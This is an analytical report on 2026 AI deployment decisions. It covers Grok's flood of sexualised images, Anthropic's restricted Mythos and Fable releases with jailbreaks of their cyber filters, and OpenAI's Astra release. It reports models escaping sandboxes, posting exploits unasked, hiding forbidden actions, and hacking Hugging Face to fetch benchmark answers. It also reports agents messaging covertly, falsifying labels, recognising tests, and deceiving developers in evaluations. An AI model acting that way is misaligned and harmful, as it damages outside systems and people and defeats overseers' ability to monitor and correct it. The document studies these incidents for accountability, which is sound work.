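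The best estimates come from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). They counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They used one AI model to identify images of women in a sample of 525,000 and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

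The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk has sued, took a random sample of 20,000 images and classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in 11 days. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children and counted swimwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of an earlier sample showed people in "minimal attire".

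CCDH's most quoted figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is extrapolated from 101 images in its sample, each representing about 231 on X. Random sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That is stronger than the evidence allows, because CCDH estimated apparent ages and didn't apply a legal test. CCDH also didn't examine the original photos or the prompts, or establish consent, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. Some of the 3 million sexualised images will have been pictures people made of themselves, but no plausible correction would make the problem small.

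### Limiting the feature to paying users

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January Grok's account had posted that "lapses in safeguards" existed and that a fix was urgent. The undressing was therefore a known problem by that date at the latest. On 8 or 9 January, depending on the time zone, X limited image requests to Grok's account to paying subscribers. At the average rate given by the Times, 200,000 a day, Grok made about a million sexualised images of women in the five days between 3 and 8 January.

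The limit reduced the number of images, and Conger and colleagues call the drop significant. But so many were being made before it that even if subscribers had accounted for only 5% of them, 10,000 a day would have remained. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for fake sexual content, hosted 43,000 videos in total at its peak.

xAI said the limit would stop anonymous users from abusing the tool, DW reports. A card on file makes a user easier to trace and probably deters some people. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, quotes two people who doubted that the limit would do much. Henry Ajder, who studies deepfakes, pointed out that false details and temporary payment methods are easy to get, and that tracing happens only after the image exists. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's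 children, said that many of the accounts making explicit images of her were already verified.

Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics told WIRED in *X Didn’t Fix Grok's ‘Undressing’ Problem* that paying users were still making the same sort of requests and getting the same sort of images, "just fewer than before". The limit also covered only one route to the tool. Gold reported in *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation* that an "edit image" button on X still worked without a subscription, and the separate Grok app stayed free.

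A fee works reasonably well against spam because each message earns the sender very little, but it works much less well here. At the $8 a month St. Clair was paying, someone who made 400 images in a month would pay two cents for each. The person in the picture bears the harm but has no part in the transaction. The British prime minister's spokesperson said the change merely made the production of unlawful images "a premium service". The fee also gives the company a small financial reason to keep the feature, though nobody has published how many people subscribed for it.

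X could have switched off photo editing for everyone until a filter was ready. Users would have lost a feature that was a few days old. xAI had taken a similar step in July, when it paused Grok's public replies within a day of seeing the antisemitic posts.

### The later blocks

On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, such as bikinis, for all users, "including paid subscribers". The Washington Times (2026) noted reports that the block wasn't working yet. X also blocked all users from generating such images through Grok on X in places where they are illegal.

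Grok's public account improved. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to under 10% by 13 and 14 January. Limiting image generation to paying users would alone cut the number of images, but there is no obvious reason it would cut the share so much, so X had probably changed its filters too. This is fair evidence for the company's claim that it was fixing the problem.

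The blocks didn't extend to Grok's app or website, where AI Forensics found full nudity and sexual acts. Between 14 and 16 January, nine Reuters reporters uploaded photos of themselves fully clothed to the chatbot and asked for sexualised versions. It complied with 45 of 55 requests, dev.ua reports. In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned that the person pictured was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the image would be used to humiliate that person. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

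Removal was slow too. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public, according to Holyrood.

### The Pentagon and the regulators

| Date | xAI and X | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | | The Pentagon announces a deal to put Grok on its internal AI platform |
| 29 December | X launches photo editing with Grok | |
| 8–9 January 2026 | X limits the Grok account's image tool to subscribers | The European Commission orders X to preserve documents |
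| 12 January | | Britain opens an investigation; Malaysia's block is in force; the US defence secretary says Grok will go live on military networks |
| 14 January | X announces blocks for all users | |
| 26 January | | The Commission opens a formal investigation |

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said on 12 January that Grok would start running inside the Pentagon's networks later that month, alongside Google's model. The department had decided to use Grok before the image feature existed, so its decision in January was to continue.

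That can be defended, since staff using a chatbot on a closed network can't post pictures of strangers to X, and the faulty feature had little to do with military work. How xAI had handled its failures is more relevant. The company had changed instructions without catching the effects, announced fixes that only partly worked, and launched a tool that could obviously be used for abuse. Vergnolle cites Washington Post reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A customer planning to use the model for sensitive work could reasonably have asked for evidence that this had changed, but Hegseth did not publicly require any.

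Asian governments acted fastest. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed within a day or so. Both restored access within about three weeks, after X gave assurances. India opened an inquiry.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, and that many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it. Ofcom therefore has the most power over the public account and probably much less over the private app. X had largely fixed the public account but not the app.

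Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that, as of 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not issued even a provisional finding. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

EU law came closest to setting a condition before launch. The Digital Services Act requires a very large platform to send the Commission a risk assessment before it deploys features that critically affect its risks, and the Commission is investigating whether X did so for Grok, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X* (2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reports that the Commission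 held off on emergency measures because X kept adjusting its filters. The case was still open in early December 2026. The Commission had fined X €120 million a year earlier, but for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and denying data to researchers, according to IT-Online.

### xAI's defence and the question of motive

Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*, citing the BBC, reports that Musk said critics wanted an "excuse for censorship". The objection has some force against the most drastic remedy, a court order blocking X in Britain, because it would also cut off a great deal of lawful speech. But it has very little force against a filter that stops Grok from undressing strangers in images, which X itself adopted within days.

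The company also put the responsibility on users. An X spokesperson told TechSpot that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Punishing those users is reasonable, but Grok made the images and its own account published them, which is different from hosting what somebody else uploads. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Nolan that this was the first time a platform itself had generated such pornography at scale.

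xAI's reasons for leaving the feature running are much less certain than its actions. Musk promoted the image tool, and on 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced record engagement without mentioning the images. Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. Vergnolle goes further and writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for speed, edginess and market value. St. Clair called the pay limit a "money grab". These explanations are all inferences. A safety team of two or three people would explain the missing filter just as well. But it wouldn't explain why xAI waited at least five days after Grok's account acknowledged the lapses, because switching off a feature doesn't take a large team.

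## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6: access for chosen organisations first

xAI went on adding users to Grok while its faults were on public display. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model because it was too good at something. Claude Mythos Preview could find a security flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. People who maintain software want that ability so that they can repair their programs first, and criminals want it so that they can attack before the repair. Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without losing what made the model useful to defenders, so it restricted who could use it.

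### The partner programme

Anthropic's launch post of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, on terms that allowed only cybersecurity work.

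Anthropic had unusually concrete evidence of danger. It had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes results from outside testers. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed against a simulated industrial control system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a closed-off computer for testing). The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results apply mainly to small, poorly protected companies.

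Anthropic's scaling policy didn't require the restriction, since its capability thresholds don't cover cyberattacks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from the public altogether. He thinks the case for withholding was much stronger this time, because Anthropic had working exploits, while OpenAI had acted out of general precaution.

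Anthropic didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous model in its Opus line. It didn't say what share of attacks they would have to stop. It monitored partners' suspicious requests but didn't block them, because a filter would have interfered with their work.

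### Reckless behaviour before the launch

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model by almost every measure, but also thought it probably posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour of any model it had released. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and people supervise it less because it is usually reliable.

The worst incidents involved earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites. In another case, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down everyone else's similar jobs despite warnings to be careful. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, it appeared to recognise that an action was forbidden, take it anyway and try to hide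 it. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in its own use of the model. The final version had produced none as severe, although it still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

Anthropic had held the first version back from wide internal use for a 24-hour review, which it had never done before. The review didn't show how serious the problem was. The incidents happened in long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic had trouble imitating in its automated audits. The company admits it hadn't known how risky the early versions were when it gave them to staff. It had also shared them with some outside pilot users.

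Anthropic therefore knew about the model's recklessness when the partner programme began. It disclosed the problem and urged partners not to use the model where a reckless act could do damage that was hard to reverse. This was fair because the partners were about 50 expert organisations, which could be expected to read the warning.

### Fable 5, nine weeks later

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an extension of the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries and said the company had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone.

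Work on the safeguards must have been well advanced by 2 June. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before launch, and by 5 June outsiders had made about 100,000 attempts to break a similar set. In its 2 June post, the company may have meant only that it hadn't finished judging the safeguards, but a partner who read the post would reasonably have expected a longer wait.

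Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released the same day, are the same new model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair compares their abilities with Mythos Preview's. In the Firefox test below, the model gets 250 attempts to turn known crashes into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed.

| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | About 50 organisations, then up to 200 | A small number of vetted partners | Anyone |
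| Risky cyber requests | Monitored but not blocked | Relevant safeguards lifted | Blocked, or sent to the weaker Opus 4.8 |
| Working Firefox exploits | 70.8% | 88.4% | Not reported; Opus 4.8 managed 8.8% |

The main change between the preview and the public release was in how suspicious conversations are blocked. In Fable 5, a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to stop the conversation. Anthropic made this filter broad enough to catch many harmless requests too, so that an attacker who got slightly past it would still get nothing dangerous. Anthropic also began keeping customer data for 30 days to study attacks. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative"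 and expected fewer false alarms over time.

Anthropic published a lot of evidence about how well the filter worked:

- Its own automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and its ordinary safeguards.
- The 100,000 outside attempts, on a version of Opus 4.8 with similar filters, produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one, meaning a method that unlocks most or all cyber tasks.
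- A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions and no successes.
- In a benchmark of long exploit-writing tasks, the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs, on average after 27 turns, which could leave room for a short task to finish.

The contests tested the safeguards less severely than a real attack would, because participants couldn't automate their attempts through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made more progress. Within a few hours its staff had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole one. They were still working on it when Anthropic released the model.

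This is much better evidence than Microsoft or Google offered when they widened access, and the drop from 57% to 5% is large. But Anthropic expected its filters to withstand only "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and a public model faces attackers for months. The release therefore depended on Anthropic noticing a serious jailbreak and blocking it before many people used it. That may be a sound plan, but it is a weaker condition than "highly robust safeguards", the phrase Anthropic had used a week earlier.

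Anthropic also at least partly kept its promise to try the safeguards on an Opus model first. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had cyber filters, but the much stricter version went to testers and contestants, so ordinary customers first encountered it in Fable 5.

The new model had also got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic mostly dealt with this by changing the standing instructions in its own app, and planned to fix it in training later. The partner programme was very unlikely to reveal this fault, because security engineers were using the model to look for bugs.

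### The directive of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

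The letter gave no details of the concern. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow jailbreak and argued that recalling models on such grounds would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

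On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after going offline. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also raised more false alarms during routine coding. Tom's Hardware pointed out that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing about techniques nobody has found yet, and that the model still has the underlying ability.

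That criticism also weakens the government's case. Blocking one technique wasn't enough to justify Fable 5's return if the jailbreak had revealed a serious weakness, and there was little reason to take the model away from everyone if it hadn't. Anthropic reports that several weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. It also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

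Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those that other public models pose. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (2026).

The best reply to Stamos is that a narrow jailbreak can become broader, as the British testers' jailbreak had within about two days. The government may also have had evidence it didn't publish. But these would have been reasons to test Fable 5 quickly or suspend its cyber features. An order based on nationality is poorly suited to the danger, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can, and the order cut off foreign defenders.

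### GPT-5.6 and the 30-day review

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It set up a voluntary framework under which federal agencies can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before public release. The order also created a clearinghouse through which agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. By late June, officials hadn't finished working out the framework.

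OpenAI went through an early version of this process. On 26 June it announced three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, but at the government's request opened them only to a small group. The Associated Press reported that the group consisted of roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI didn't name, and that the administration had approved them. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

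The company had already spent several weeks attacking and strengthening its safeguards. It said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and didn't cross the company's risk threshold, but might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools.

OpenAI wrote that this kind of arrangement shouldn't "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It accepted the arrangement because this was the fastest route to a wider release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*.

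OpenAI released the models to the public in July. It had promised to keep testing during the preview, and government partners carried out safety evaluations. Nextgov, in *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released*, could not establish whether the models had changed as a result, and OpenAI didn't answer its questions. If the models didn't change, the testers may have found nothing serious or may have had too little time, and outsiders can't tell which without published results.

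The review also may not have been fully voluntary. OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline, so refusing would have looked risky. A company that agrees still doesn't know what standard its model has to meet. Anthropic had given the US government access to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and the Commerce Department acted against the model anyway. A 30-day review would be far more useful to both sides if the government stated what results would block a release and promised not to reopen the question without new evidence of similar weight.

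### Does it help to let defenders in first?

The main argument for a preview limited to selected organisations is that it gives people time to repair their software before attackers get the same tool. According to Anthropic's progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox.

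Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was in worse shape. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, and it had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected to confirm nearly 3,900 serious flaws from its existing scans, so maintainers had fixed about 2% of the likely total. The true figure is somewhat higher, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

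Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, but it released Fable 5 only 63 days after announcing the partner programme. Fable 5 has a filter that blocks most security work, so the release didn't give attackers the same tool. But the defenders' head start now depended on that filter as well as on the list of partners.

A second argument is that problems surface among users who can be held to account. Anthropic knows who its partners are, limits by contract what they may do, and can expect a competent bug report when something goes wrong. Microsoft had none of these advantages with the people on Bing's waitlist.

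Critics answer that this makes access a privilege. Willison thought the number of vulnerabilities might justify a huge investment, but called the restriction bad news for "those of us who are not trusted partners". ABI Research thought it practical to start with the largest companies, whose software affects the most people, but contrary to the openness behind much of AI's progress. Anthropic's own figures support the complaint. The company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the most advanced cyber tools, and about 200 had been offered them.

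Everyone else may be losing less than it appears from those numbers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product for business customers, those customers used it with Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. They could move quickly because they were fixing their own code. The main shortage seems to be of people who can check and install repairs, so paying maintainers might help more than giving them a better tool for finding bugs. Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source security groups looks small beside $100 million in credits for finding more bugs.

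The other common objection is that rivals will soon have the same ability. Anthropic itself predicted in June that many companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November, lists a score of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on one hacking benchmark and 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, though each company's models faced different tasks. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Restricting any one model therefore gains perhaps half a year, about as long as OpenAI gained by withholding GPT-2. That delay is worth having if people use it to patch vulnerabilities, and it is a reason to give more defenders access quickly.

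Anthropic has moved in that direction. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and the original partners have joined that scheme. Only vetted organisations can still use the Mythos models. The preview has become a permanent division between customers, in which the public gets a filtered model and those who pass a check get a less restricted one.

### Break-ins during tests

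Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal the behaviour. Partly because of these disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

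The partner programme could have given some warning. Partners ran the model for long periods on networked computers, a setting Anthropic had struggled to imitate in its audits, so they had a better chance of seeing it go beyond its task. Anthropic also knew from its own use that earlier versions would break through restrictions to finish a job. In the sandbox test, one had gained broad internet access from a system that was supposed to reach only a few services.

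This failure was much less likely to appear among partners. They were mostly examining their own software, which they knew was real, so they had little reason to tell the model it was in a simulation. Anthropic had also sensibly advised them to keep the model away from places where a mistake would be hard to undo, which made dramatic failures rarer. And if the model had entered an outsider's system, the owner would have had no connection to the programme and might never have known which company to contact.

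Choosing customers carefully couldn't have prevented these break-ins either, because they happened during tests. A longer review before release means more tests of this kind, with the model's hacking ability deliberately switched on. Someone needs to check that the test computers are cut off from the internet before the first run, which may be months before the model has any customers.

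## GPT-6 Astra, 6.1 and 6.2: a delay, a cancellation and two releases

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents also broke out of a hacking test and into another company's systems. OpenAI responded partly by slowing the training of its next models. Over the next four months it delayed and then released GPT-6 Astra, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The Hugging Face breach and the training pause

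Hugging Face runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a difficult benchmark in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the agents weren't supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents left messages for one another in a shared service for installing software, and used flaws in that service to get online. They then searched other companies' computers for ExploitGym's answers. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data and a set of credentials.

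Most of the problem came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, played a smaller part by copying some private evaluation data into a public dataset, and Astra wasn't involved.

Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up. Many already had the right flag but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some elaborate cheating, which may have made the research model more willing to cheat again.

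OpenAI could have caught this earlier. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know how significant that was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened. Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

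OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company isolated test computers more strictly and extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as Sol. If the monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

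GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available to the public throughout. To justify this, OpenAI said its tests after the breach showed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. That is plausible, since the agents had been working with reduced safeguards, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and already knew what the attack looked like.

### The Critical rating

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

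- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them, without human help
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI said it would strengthen its testing and security, and it paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, but restricting access is different from slowing development. A White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI told the administration about the delay voluntarily. Astra had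 no public release date, so outsiders can't measure the length of the delay.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. It had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits on the length of each attempt. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

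In separate tests led by experts, Astra built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gained full control of a well-defended operating system. These results fit the first condition fairly well. But one browser and one operating system aren't obviously "many" systems, so OpenAI seems to have erred on the side of the higher rating.

Under the strictest rule in its framework, OpenAI must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Astra was the first model to reach that level, but OpenAI halted only part of the work on it. That is defensible, because OpenAI hadn't settled the rating on 7 August, and it had specified the safeguards by the time it did.

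### A release in stages

On 3 September OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers were to follow within days, and companies on the Enterprise plan had to enable the model themselves. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says this version would review and patch code but refuse more advanced security work, such as writing an exploit to demonstrate a flaw. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and other defenders were to get them later through the Daybreak Blue programme.

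OpenAI also applied its internal monitoring to the public product, where it can pause a task and ask the user to review the next action. For developers using the API, the task stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own vulnerabilities.

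The two stages addressed different risks. The first organisations got access only a few days before everyone else, which was too little time to reveal much. The restriction on advanced cyber work was more useful because it had no fixed end date and covered the ability that had caused the delay.

### The evidence in favour

OpenAI had good evidence that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model it was replacing. The table draws on *Path to Astra* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

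| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disallowed cyber requests in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked an off-limits target during very hard hacking tasks | 56% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace tasks, with OpenAI's usual instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Did something seriously unauthorised or harmful in simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

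The first row means that the share of jailbreak attempts that got past the model fell from 41% to 8.5%. Some of that drop may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI built a similar set, described in the system card, by having automated attackers write prompts against its earlier models, which makes those models look worse. But half of that set came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, so Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise one attacker's style. The 41% and 8.5% figures both leave out the filters that OpenAI adds around the model.

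OpenAI designed the test in the second row after the Hugging Face breach. The test uses the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with a second flag placed in a nearby service that is easier to break into but isn't part of the assignment. A well-behaved model should leave that service alone however often it fails at the assigned task. Astra never attacked the service, and it solved the assigned task legitimately 1.3% of the time.

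OpenAI has published three different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. *Path to Astra* gives 56%, the system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, and the launch post gives 48.2%. All three are for hard ExploitGym problems with a target outside the assignment and a model without its production safeguards, so they probably come from different runs or versions of one test. Reasoning effort doesn't easily explain the gap, because the launch post is supposed to report the maximum at any effort. The gap doesn't change the comparison much, since Astra scored zero in every version, but it suggests that Sol's figure could shift by several percentage points for reasons OpenAI hasn't explained.

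The last row is probably the most informative. OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, had each model write the next turn, and used an automated monitor to grade the result. Serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, occurred 34 times with Astra and 73 times with Sol, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Astra's incident rate is about half of Sol's, but Astra would still do more total harm if its average incident were more than about 2.1 times as damaging (73 ÷ 34). That is plausible for a model that can take over a well-defended computer by itself. This is presumably why OpenAI put monitoring on the public product as well.

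### The correction of 9 September

Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the part of the system card about Astra's behaviour to distinguish the tests it had built after training from the rest, and to explain how the planted-flag test related to training. OpenAI had penalised cheating in general but hadn't trained the model on planted flags. That makes the zero on this test more impressive, because Astra applied a general lesson to a new situation.

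The revision also warned that an absence of failures in the tests "does not establish reliability across settings". The planted-flag test used only two services, so it gives limited evidence about anything else. OpenAI told readers to consider the good results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and signs that Astra could recognise a test.

This qualification was reasonable and fairly large. It would have been more useful on 3 September, when the launch post called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and customers were deciding whether to trust it with their accounts.

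Astra's ability to recognise tests weakened the evidence about its behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to examine a nearly final version. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning showed that it recognised the evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence in either direction. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

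### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before the public release and got the result least consistent with OpenAI's own tests. It gave the model difficult hacking evaluations in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, so no real system was at risk. AISI also turned off the filters meant to block unauthorised cyber activity to see what the model would attempt.

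In 60 of 499 samples (12%), Astra attacked targets outside its assignment. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented identities to deceive their developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. It often asked for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated replies. When AISI changed the instructions to explicitly rule out internet access, attacks fell to 2 in 500 samples.

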